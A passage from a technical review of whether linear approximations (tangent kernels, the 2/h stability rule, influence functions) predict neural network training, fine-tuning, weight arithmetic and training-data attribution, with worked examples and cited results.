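They also tested whether a better kernel would close the gap. A kernel taken from a network after training on n examples, then fitted to the same n examples, does about as well as the network. This supports the claim that the network's advantage comes from the change in its kernel. But to keep matching the network, the kernel has to keep changing as the data grow. Kernels frozen after training on 16,000 and 64,000 examples had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. The later kernel was more accurate, but neither improved as much with more data as the network did.

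### Does the kernel ever settle?

If the kernel changed quickly and then stopped, a theory could treat the first few epochs, or passes through the data, separately and use a linear model for the rest. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues found something close to this in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, linearized it at various points, and from each point continued training only the linear model. When they linearized after three or four epochs, the error was at most a third of what the initial kernel gave. When they linearized after 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model did as well as a fully trained network.

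They tracked the kernel with a measure called kernel distance:

1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖‖K′‖)

Here ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of products of matching entries in two kernel matrices, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The kernel changed quickly in the first epochs, then slowed to a low, constant speed, even when the learning rate never dropped.

Kernel distance ignores the kernel's overall size, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that a network has stayed close to its linear approximation. In the two-weight network with a target of 4, the kernel grows from 2xx′ to 8xx′, which accounts for the fourfold difference in speed noted earlier, but the kernel distance is exactly zero.

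Vyas and colleagues disputed the idea of two phases. They measured the error of kernels extracted during training and plotted it against time, with logarithmic scales on both axes. After the initial half-epoch, the points fell on a nearly straight line, and the trend had not slowed by the time the network had fitted over 95% of its training examples. A power law can look like two phases on ordinary axes and a straight line on logarithmic ones. For example, if the error is 40% after one epoch, 20% after four, 10% after 16 and 5% after 64, the curve on ordinary axes drops steeply and then flattens, even though each fourfold increase in training halves the error.

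Vyas and colleagues interpret the kernel's performance better, and they regard their data as compatible with the earlier results. Fort and colleagues themselves found that the kernel kept changing throughout training. But they also have separate evidence for an early transition, which the choice of axes cannot explain. They copied a network partway through training and trained the copies on different random orderings of the data. Copies made at the start ended in solutions separated by a ridge of high error. For copies made after two to five epochs, the ridge had nearly vanished.

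Fort and colleagues also repeated the comparison with extremely small learning rates. Ordinary training still beat linearized training in the first few epochs, so large steps were not the only cause of the gap. Freezing the kernel partway through training may well work for a given dataset, but the frozen-kernel exponents suggest that the right time to freeze it comes later for larger datasets.

### A counting limit on fixed kernels

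On some tasks, every fixed kernel provably fails. Let the inputs be strings of n bits, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The parity of a set S of k bits is their product, χ_S(x). There are C(n,k) such parities, one for each way to choose k bits from n. Each has variance 1. Any two are uncorrelated, because some bit appears in only one of them, and averaging their product over that bit gives zero.

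Fix a kernel and m training inputs. Whatever the labels, the fitted function has the form

f(x) = c₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + cₘΘ(x, xₘ)

so it lies in a space V spanned by m functions. The labels affect only the coefficients. The largest share of the variance of χ_S that any function in V can explain is the squared length of the projection of χ_S onto V.

Now add up these shares over all C(n,k) parities. Choose functions v₁, v₂ and so on, at most m of them, that have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span V. The total is the sum of ⟨χ_S, vⱼ⟩² over every S and every j. For a single vⱼ, the sum over S is at most 1, since the parities are themselves at right angles and the squared components of a vector cannot add up to more than its squared length. The total is therefore at most m, and the average share is at most

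m / C(n,k)

With n = 40 and k = 3 there are 9,880 parities, so 1,000 examples allow a fixed kernel to explain at most about 10% of the variance on average. Reaching 90% takes at least 8,892 examples. (A nonzero starting output adds one more function to the space, which replaces m by m + 1.)

Thirty random examples almost always contain enough information to rule out every triple of bits except the right one, so a program that tried all 9,880 triples would find it. A fixed kernel has trouble because it must spread its m functions over every parity that could be the target.

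A network that changes its features can concentrate on the relevant input bits. One example is a single neuron that outputs the cube of w·x, with all 40 weights starting at 1, trained on a three-bit parity. Averaged over all inputs, the first gradient is 6 for each of the three relevant weights and exactly 0 for the other 37, so the first step changes only the three relevant weights.

Noise in the gradient reduces this advantage. A single example contributes random noise of about 206 to each component, so the step needs about 19,000 examples for the signal to be four times as large as the noise, which is more than the kernel needs. But the noise grows in proportion to n, so the number of examples the step needs grows as n², while the number of parities grows as n³. With 400 bits, the single step needs about 1.9 million examples and a fixed kernel at least 9.5 million. This calculation does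 not predict how real networks would do, because they take many steps with many neurons. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite several proofs, from 2019 to 2021, that networks outperform kernel methods on some tasks.

The limit also holds only on average over tasks. A kernel with the right three bits built in would easily learn their parity but fail on most others. Architecture can supply this kind of prior knowledge for natural data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) showed that infinitely wide convolutional networks avoid the usual explosion in data requirements as input dimension grows, if the target depends on small local patches.

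Parities also suggest a possible explanation for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. The network may first fit the examples lazily, as its linearization would. In the parity task, a suitable kernel could match all 1,000 labels and still explain no more than 10% of the variance on new inputs. If the weights keep changing after that, the features may eventually come to suit the task, and test accuracy would then jump. The gradient of the squared loss vanishes once the errors are zero, but a penalty on large weights would keep the weights changing. If this explanation is right, the kernel should change substantially before test accuracy rises, and scaling up the output as Chizat and colleagues did should lengthen the delay.

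### Feature learning at infinite width

Infinite width does not by itself make a network lazy. In the network with n pairs of weights, replace the factor 1/√n by 1/n and raise the learning rate by a factor of n to compensate. Each pair now has to change by a fixed amount however many pairs there are. For a target of 4, the kernel grows to about 4.1 times its starting size at every width. (With a one-dimensional input it can only grow. With richer inputs it can also rotate towards the task.)

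Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a small network with three hidden neurons. As they widened the two-layer networks, test error became high with the 1/√n factor but stayed close to zero with 1/n.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, extends this idea to deep networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, say it is meant to keep the activations, gradients and updates in every layer at a stable size as the width grows. In the version they give for AdamW, a common optimizer, developers who make the network r times wider divide the hidden weights' starting variance and learning rate, and the network's output, by r. They can then tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and carry them over to a large one. A model about 500 neurons wide is often enough for this tuning.

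Millidge's argument that a Taylor expansion should fit larger networks better therefore depends on how people scale them up. The fit does improve with width under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues analysed, but under μP wider networks keep learning features, so there is no reason to expect the linearization at the start of training to become more accurate. Lavie and colleagues judge that practical networks are often far from the lazy limit.

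### The kernel view in 2025 and 2026

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) defend the kernel in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, arguing that the division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. The activation of each neuron in a very wide layer hardly changes, but they found that the combined change across the layer does not vanish. If n activations each change by 1/√n, the whole vector of activations moves a distance of 1. They also proved that the activations of the last hidden layer do not stay constant. They consider the kernel a good baseline and think its exact solutions can stand in for networks too large to train.

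They are right about the movement, but it doesn't supply what the linear model lacks. The full vector of activations has a length of order √n, so a movement of 1 is a vanishing fraction of it as n grows. The kernel remains fixed in the limit, and the counting argument above applies to any fixed kernel, however the activations move collectively. The kernel is easier to defend as a baseline. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which such kernels often beat finite fully connected networks, though ordinary convolutional networks usually beat the kernels.

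They also answer an objection about depth. As an infinitely wide network gets deeper, the kernel's predictions on new inputs stop depending on the data. They show that increasing the depth slowly enough as the dataset grows, and stopping training at a suitable time, can avoid this.

Other theorists have kept the kernel and moved the point at which they compute it. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, use the gradients at the trained weights to bound the gap between training error and expected error. For a model linear in its weights, their bound depends on

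Σⱼ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))²

where the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of gradient features and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. An eigenvalue far above λ contributes nearly 1 to the sum and one far below it contributes almost nothing, so the sum roughly counts the directions that the model really uses. For a real network, a further term corrects for curvature. A network with millions of weights can get a small count if training has compressed its features, and their experiments on synthetic and benchmark datasets show such compression.

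The bound covers new noisy labels at the same inputs, not unseen inputs. It also requires a trained network, so although the kernel computed after training can help explain why the network generalizes, it cannot replace the training run. Avoiding that run was the original appeal of linearizing at the start of training.

### A test for today's large models

The direct comparisons above used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. For large language models, the most informative test would combine the methods of Fort and colleagues with those of Vyas and colleagues. Researchers would train language models of increasing width with an ordinary recipe and save each one at several points in training, including the start. From each saved point, they would train both the ordinary model and the linearized model on the same data in the same order, then compare their loss on new text and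 their predictions on individual passages.

A program can compute the linearized output directly by adding the saved model's output to the derivative of that output along the change in the weights. This takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary step and avoids constructing the full kernel, which would be impractical at that scale.

The optimistic view predicts that the gap between a network and its linear approximation at the starting point shrinks as the models widen. If learning depends mainly on the nonlinear part, the gap should persist at every width and grow with the amount of data. Repeating the runs with μP and with the scaling of Jacot and colleagues would show how much the answer depends on the developer's choice of scaling. The runs from later saved points would show how much training a model needs before a linear approximation accurately describes the rest, and whether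 that amount keeps growing with the dataset, as it seems to for small image classifiers.

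## Does linear stability theory predict when training becomes unstable?

Linear stability theory correctly predicts when gradient descent begins to oscillate. It also predicts that the oscillations will grow without limit, but in ordinary networks they usually don't. The theory has done better on looped language models, where it helped researchers find and fix a cause of failed training runs.

### The 2/h rule

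The previous section mostly assumed very small training steps, but developers use larger ones to save time. Suppose the loss is ½·s·x², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the curvature. The slope is s·x, so gradient descent with step size h moves x to

x − h·s·x = (1 − h·s)·x

The error shrinks if the factor 1 − h·s lies between −1 and 1, so training converges if the curvature s is below 2/h and diverges if it is above. With h = 0.1, the threshold is 20. A curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the error changes sign and halves in size at every step. A curvature of 25 gives a factor of −1.5, so the error grows about 58-fold in ten steps.

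With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. Training diverges if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, exceeds 2/h. This rule is exact for a linearized network trained on squared error, because its loss is quadratic. For a real network, the rule relies on a linear approximation of the gradient around the current weights.

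### What networks do at the threshold

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tested the rule with full-batch training, which uses the whole dataset at every step. Sharpness tended to rise during training, which they called progressive sharpening. In one run, a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with h = 0.01. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew, as the theory predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

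But the network did not diverge. Its loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over longer ones, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The researchers named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven small image classifiers with two loss functions, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in deep linear networks. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new threshold of 300.

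Staying below the threshold is possible but slow. For a VGG image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 in a run that approximated training with infinitely small steps. To remain stable throughout, training would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training with a step size of 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, took 329 steps.

### The catapult effect

A year earlier, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, had found a related escape from divergence at the very start of training. They analysed the network of n weight pairs from the previous section, but with random starting weights and a single training example, x = 1 with label 0. Its output f and its tangent kernel λ, here a single number that also measures the curvature, change at each step according to

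f_next = (1 − hλ + h²f²/n)·f

λ_next = λ + (h·f²/n)(hλ − 4)

These equations are exact. If the width n is infinite, the terms with n disappear, the curvature λ stays fixed, and the 2/h rule holds. At finite width, those terms eventually matter as the output grows, and they reduce λ if hλ is below 4.

With n = 1,000, h = 1.5 and starting values f = 1 and λ = 2, the curvature is above the threshold of 1.33, so the linear model predicts that the output doubles in size at every step.

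| Step | Actual output | Kernel λ | Output in the linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.99 | 4 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 1.87 | 16 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 1.52 | −32 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 0.56 | 64 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 256 |

The linear model is accurate for the first few steps, when the loss explodes. The output then shrinks towards zero and the curvature settles at about 0.12.

Extra width only delays the escape, because the output must first reach a size of about √n. The output grows exponentially, so this takes a number of steps proportional to log n. The linear description of very wide networks therefore fails at these step sizes if training lasts long enough.

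In this model, the starting curvature λ₀ sets the boundaries between three training regimes. Training is lazy for step sizes below 2/λ₀, goes through a catapult between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and diverges above 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three regimes in deep networks, though ReLU networks could train with step sizes up to about 12/λ₀. In one small ReLU network, a linearization made after ten steps, when the catapult was over, matched the real network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λ₀. This shows that a linear approximation can become useful again after training leaves the region where it failed.

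### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The catapult happens when the step size is too large for the starting curvature. At the edge of stability, the curvature starts low and rises to the stability threshold during training. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why it stops rising there.

Let w be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction and x the displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is

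∇L(w + x·u) ≈ ∇L(w) + s·x·u + ½x²·∇s(w)

The quadratic model contains only the first two terms. The third comes from the cubic part of the loss and points in the direction in which the sharpness s rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness. The second term changes sign as the weights swing back and forth, so it largely cancels over time, while the effects of the third add up because it depends on x².

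Write y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/h. Under simplifying assumptions, the two quantities change as follows:

x_next ≈ −(1 + h·y)·x

y_next ≈ y + h·(p − ½c·x²)

Here p is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and c is the squared length of ∇s. With h = 0.1, p = 1 and c = 2, the cycle has four stages:

1. While the swings are tiny, the sharpness rises by 0.1 per step until it passes the threshold of 20.
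2. Above the threshold the swings grow. At a sharpness of 21, they grow by 10% per step.
3. Once x exceeds 1, the cubic term outweighs the upward push. At x = 2, the sharpness falls by 0.3 per step.
4. When the sharpness drops below 20, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again.

The quadratic model treats the sharpness as constant, so it describes only the second stage. Its threshold still matters, because gradient descent ends up reducing the loss roughly as if the sharpness were constrained to be at most 2/h.

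Damian and colleagues accurately predicted the loss and sharpness of a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. Their analysis covers only the case where one eigenvalue reaches the stability threshold, though several often do. It also assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that progressive sharpening increases with dataset size, depth and batch size.

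### Predicting the average path

With several eigenvalues at the threshold, the oscillations interact and can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up on predicting individual steps and predicted the average path instead. Averaged over the swings, x is zero but x² has some positive value σ². The average path then follows

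dw/dt = −h·(∇L + ½σ²·∇s)

To find σ², they required the sharpness to stay at 2/h. Along this path, the sharpness changes at the rate h·(p − ½c·σ²), which is zero when σ² = 2p/c. In the example above, this gives σ² = 1. The oscillations also raise the average loss above the loss at the centre by ½·s·σ², or σ²/h. With several unstable directions, a matrix replaces σ².

They tested this "central flow" on six architectures, including a vision transformer, a sequence transformer and Mamba (a newer type of sequence model). It generally stayed close to the real path through weight space and predicted the smoothed loss curve. It was less accurate with large steps, ReLU or cross-entropy loss. Very large steps sometimes make real training diverge, but the central flow never diverges. It therefore describes training that continues at the edge of stability much better than it predicts which runs will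 fail.

### Adam, small batches and large models

Most language models train with Adam or a close relative. Adam adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients and adds momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps. The relevant quantity is then the sharpness after this rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives its threshold as

(2/h)·(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

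where β₁ is the momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9, the threshold is 38/h. The unscaled sharpness can keep rising, which may help explain why Adam is so forgiving.

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extended central flows to Adam and tested them on three small image classifiers, one of them a transformer. The rescaled sharpness stayed within a few percent of 38/h. In a separate run with plain gradient descent, the prediction error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, then doubled when a third did. The central flow was still more than ten times closer to the real path than a model without oscillations.

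These tests all used full batches. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness does not necessarily settle at any fixed value when training uses small random batches. According to *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), later work by Andreyev and Beneventano found that small-batch training has a different stability edge, set by the curvature along the gradients of individual batches. A small-batch run may therefore already be at its stability edge even if its full-batch sharpness is well below 2/h.

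Local curvature can also be a poor guide to sudden jumps in the loss. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) analyses these jumps in training with Adam, for example in a transformer trained on modular division. The loss has a flat central region with steep walls, and the second derivative at the centre understates how steep the walls are. The region narrows during training. Once a typical step is about as wide as the region, Adam hits a wall and the loss jumps.

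Direct evidence is more limited for large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute to measure, using saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model with seven billion weights. This measure fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it. The result confirms progressive sharpening at that scale, but rising curvature alone does not show that the model is at the edge of stability.

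### Stabilizing a looped language model

A looped language model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. Earlier models of this kind often failed in training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced many of the failures to a simple linear cause. They wrote each pass through the loop as

z_next = A·z + B·e + R(z, e)

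where z is the recurrent state, e is the encoded input, A and B are matrices, and R is the nonlinear contribution of the transformer layers. They then dropped R. In the remaining linear system, the state can grow without limit if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, exceeds 1. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5, eight loops multiply the state by about 26. With 0.9, they shrink it to 43%. The 2/h rule is the same test applied to the factor 1 − h·s.

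Earlier designs either fixed the spectral radius of A at 1 or left A unconstrained during training. Prairie and colleagues tracked A during training and found that its spectral radius reached 1 or more in runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in runs that succeeded. In their model, Parcae, A is a diagonal matrix whose entries always lie between 0 and 1. They tested five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The baseline trained successfully only at the lowest rate, a version with extra normalization at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five.

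In another test, they turned a 140-million-parameter transformer into a looped model, and training diverged. Constraining A was enough to fix this. The constraint also made A diagonal, so the test doesn't quite isolate the effect of the spectral radius, but the pattern in the unconstrained runs supports the same explanation. At larger scale, the constraint alone didn't prevent the loss from spiking late in training, after about 170,000 steps, so they also had to normalize the input e.

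### Why the criterion worked for the loop

When gradient descent becomes unstable, the oscillations move the weights to regions of lower sharpness, which brings the factor 1 − h·s back into the stable range. In a looped model, by contrast, A stays the same through every pass of the loop, however large the state becomes. Only a later training step can change A, and the failed runs show that training does not reliably bring the radius back below 1.

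The two linear models also omit terms that behave differently. In gradient descent, the omitted term grows with x², so it eventually overtakes the linear one. In the loop, each transformer layer normalizes its input first, which limits the size of R for any given set of weights. Suppose A multiplies the state by 1.1 and everything else contributes at most 5. At a state of 10, the linear growth is only 1, and R could cancel it. At 1,000, the growth is 100, and R cannot stop it. If A multiplies by 0.9 instead, a state that starts near zero can never exceed 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Developers most need the linear model of the loop when the state grows large, and its relative accuracy improves as the state grows.

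The criterion is also much easier to enforce in a looped model than in the VGG classifier. Parcae only has to change the form of one matrix, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 6.3% lower than that of earlier looped models. Keeping the VGG classifier below its threshold would have taken at least 50 times as many training steps.

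## Does linearization predict fine-tuning, weight arithmetic and the influence of training data?

A linear approximation usually fits a pretrained model better than a randomly initialized one, and it describes some fine-tuning runs well. Adding and subtracting weight changes often works, but apparently not because the network is linear. Linear estimates of what a training example contributed have had mixed results, depending on how researchers compute the estimates and what they compare them with.

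### Why a pretrained start helps

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, usually for a particular task. The model can already do much of what the task requires, so its weights need to move less. In the two-weight network, suppose pretraining has raised both weights from 1 to 1.9, making the slope 3.61, and fine-tuning has to raise the slope to 4. The linear model gives a step of 0.103 per weight, which makes the real slope 4.011. The error is 2.7% of the intended change, compared with 75% when a single linearization covers the whole change in slope from 1 to 4.

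Pretraining also improves the kernel. If the last layer computes w·h(x), where h(x) is the vector of activations just before it, then the gradient with respect to w is h(x). The tangent kernel therefore includes h(x)·h(x′), so two inputs count as similar if the network's learned features respond to them in the same way. The output is exactly linear in w, so a network that learned an eye detector in pretraining can, even when linearized at its pretrained weights, reverse its answers about eyes by changing w alone.

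### When fine-tuning follows the kernel

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested how well linearization predicts fine-tuning in RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights that learned to fill in missing words. They turned each classification task into a missing-word problem. For a film review, they added a phrase such as "It was" followed by a blank, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They proved that fine-tuning on such a task follows a fixed kernel as the network's width approaches infinity, provided that wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving the task before fine-tuning.

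Their experiments covered 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label. They counted a run as kernel-like if it passed three checks:

- A classifier using the kernel at the pretrained weights reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linearized model, given the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel changed little during fine-tuning.

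Eight tasks consistently passed the test. With 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.7% on one set of film reviews and the kernel reached 89.2%. The gap was much larger for sorting questions by type (93.2% for fine-tuning against 77.8% for the kernel) and for judging whether one sentence follows from another (77.3% against 65.5%).

Malladi and colleagues blame the wording of the prompts for the failures. The prompt for question types was just a colon, and some of the prompts for sentence pairs put "Maybe" where it made the text ungrammatical. Prompts clearly matter, since leaving them out widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been about 3. But they also found that the kernel did poorly on two sentence-pair tasks where the pretrained model was already well above chance, which the theory does not explain.

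The linearization check is lenient, because a linear model that misses half the improvement still passes. A successful kernel also doesn't guarantee that the actual run was linear. On a task of sorting news by topic, the kernel matched fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuned model failed the check. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a small learning rate would have solved the task, but the best-scoring run used a larger one.

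They also extended the argument to LoRA, which trains a pair of thin matrices for each large weight matrix and adds their product to it. At the start of training, LoRA's gradients are random projections of the full gradients, and such projections roughly preserve inner products. If full fine-tuning follows a kernel, LoRA should therefore follow nearly the same one.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to enforce linearity instead of hoping for it. They added a penalty of ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀, and bounded the resulting gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearized counterpart. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on short film-review excerpts:

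| Penalty λ | Distance the weights moved | Divergence from the linearized model's predictions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The penalty brought the two models closer and, up to λ = 10, reduced accuracy only slightly. But at λ = 10 the weights moved 87% less than without a penalty, while the divergence fell by only 20%. At λ = 0.5 the divergence rose slightly. The distance the weights move is evidently a poor measure of how linear a run was, presumably because curvature differs so much between directions.

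Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also proposed using the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, to predict fine-tuned performance in advance. Computing it took 33 seconds for the quickest dataset and 245 for the slowest, while fine-tuning on them took 187 and 46,096 seconds. Harder datasets tended to have higher condition numbers, but the condition number was less useful within a dataset. On one set of film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which parts of the model they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

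Both studies tested a favourable case for linearization, supervised classification with a small model. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports evidence for lazy fine-tuning in LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 60 times larger. Designers of fine-tuning methods already build on the approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), for example, uses it to bring LoRA's results closer to those of full fine-tuning. The failures with RoBERTa suggest that designers should check the approximation on each kind of task, especially on long reinforcement learning runs, which differ greatly from classifying film reviews.

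### Adding and subtracting weights

A task vector is the difference between a model's fine-tuned and pretrained weights. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained weights often gives a model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one can make the model forget the corresponding task. Millidge counted the success of merging models as evidence that networks are nearly linear. Other researchers had proposed more specifically that fine-tuning stays in the linear regime, where the effects of separate weight changes on the output would add up.

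Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this proposal on CLIP, a family of models pretrained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned these models on eight image tasks, including classifying car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. They then applied each task vector τ to the network's linearization at the pretrained weights. At every model size, the resulting model was much less accurate than the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had not stayed in the linear regime. To test whether the nonlinear part mattered for the arithmetic, they also added all eight task vectors together and, in a separate test, subtracted them one at a time.

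| Model | Average accuracy with eight vectors added, smaller CLIP | The same, larger CLIP | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector, smaller CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained, no change | 48.4% | 64.4% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary network and task vectors | 71.4% | 85.1% | 24.0% |
| Linearized network, ordinary task vectors | 57.1% | 75.2% | 14.8% |
| Linearized network, fine-tuned in linearized form | 76.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% |

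Linearizing the smaller network after ordinary fine-tuning removed 14 of the 23 points gained by addition, so most of the gain depended on the nonlinear part.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. Suppose a network has four weights, all starting at 1, and its slope is a·b on images of cars and c·d on images of digits. Fine-tuning on cars raises a and b to 2, and fine-tuning on digits raises c and d to 2. Adding both task vectors gives a slope of 4 on each task, the same as fine-tuning on that task alone. The linearization at the starting weights predicts 3 for each. The arithmetic works because the tasks depend on separate weights, even though the network is far from linear over that distance.

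Linearity also does not guarantee that weight arithmetic works. In a linearized network, adding the digits vector changes the output on a picture of a car by τ_digits·∇f(x), which is zero only if the vector is at right angles to the gradient for that picture. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned linearized networks from random weights, the smaller model averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks. After they added the task vectors, it scored 3.8%, while the untrained network scored 5.3%. They concluded that weight disentanglement develops during pretraining.

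Linearization is still useful here as a method. Networks fine-tuned in linearized form had the best results in the table, beating ordinary networks by 5.1 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) instead tries to promote disentanglement by constructing the task vectors differently.

These results weaken one part of the optimistic case. If merging two models gives the expected mixture, their changes hardly interfere, but doubling one of the changes would not necessarily double its effect. In CLIP, interference grew when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues scaled task vectors beyond their original length.

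### Estimating the effect of one training example

Developers may want to know which training examples caused a model's bad behavior. They could remove an example and retrain, but that takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead give a first-order estimate of the effect of removing an example, without retraining.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, with its minimum at θ*, and let L_z be the loss on example z. Reducing the weight of z by ε moves the minimum to a point where

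∇J(θ) − ε∇L_z(θ) = 0

Since ∇J is zero at θ*, it is approximately H(θ − θ*) nearby, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Substituting this and solving for the displacement gives

θ − θ* ≈ ε·H⁻¹∇L_z(θ*)

Removing the example entirely corresponds to ε = 1/N. Multiplying the displacement by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the predicted change in that loss:

(1/N)·∇L_test·H⁻¹∇L_z

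The prediction is positive if training on z had been lowering the test loss.

A model that fits a single number θ to ten values by squared error sets θ* to their average. If the average is 5 and we remove a value of 14, the formula predicts a change of −0.9. The remaining values average 4, so the true change is −1. In this model, when we remove a share p of the data, the predicted change is always too small by the same share p, which is 0.1% for one example in a thousand and 20% for a fifth of the data.

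The derivation assumes that there is a single minimum and that training has reached it. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the estimates match retraining for logistic regression, where both assumptions hold. They then tested neural networks on handwritten digits, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under three procedures.

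| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Local adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, most correlations in the first two columns are hard to distinguish from zero. The local adjustment in the last column is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained network and raises the loss on the removed example while penalizing changes to the weights and to the network's predictions on the training data.

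Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch between influence-function estimates and retraining to five sources. The three largest were the different solution that retraining from scratch can reach, the damping term in the usual calculation that holds the weights near their current values, and the fact that training normally stops before it reaches a minimum. The other two, the linearization and the approximate calculation of the inverse Hessian, were at least ten times smaller for most networks, but the linearization error rose sharply when they removed more of the data.

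So the linear approximation was accurate for a small adjustment to an existing network, which is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this adjustment as the target for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the standard for judging estimates about groups of examples. A high score against that standard is not evidence that an estimate predicts the effect of retraining.

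Retraining is also a noisy test of influence predictions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that single retraining runs vary so much with the random seed that the effect of one example is undetectable, and the correlation with predictions is close to zero. Averaging over hundreds of seeds raised the correlation to nearly 90%. This shows that single examples have predictable average effects, but it does not validate the classical formula, because the predictions came from a method that follows the training process.

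### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid both the noise and the assumption of a minimum. They give each training example a weight wᵢ in the loss, where 1 means present and 0 means removed. With the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, the whole training run is a function f(w) from these data weights to, say, the loss on a test example. Its linearization is

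f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)·∂f/∂wᵢ

MAGIC computes the derivatives exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Its estimate is linear in the data weights, but it does not linearize the network or its training.

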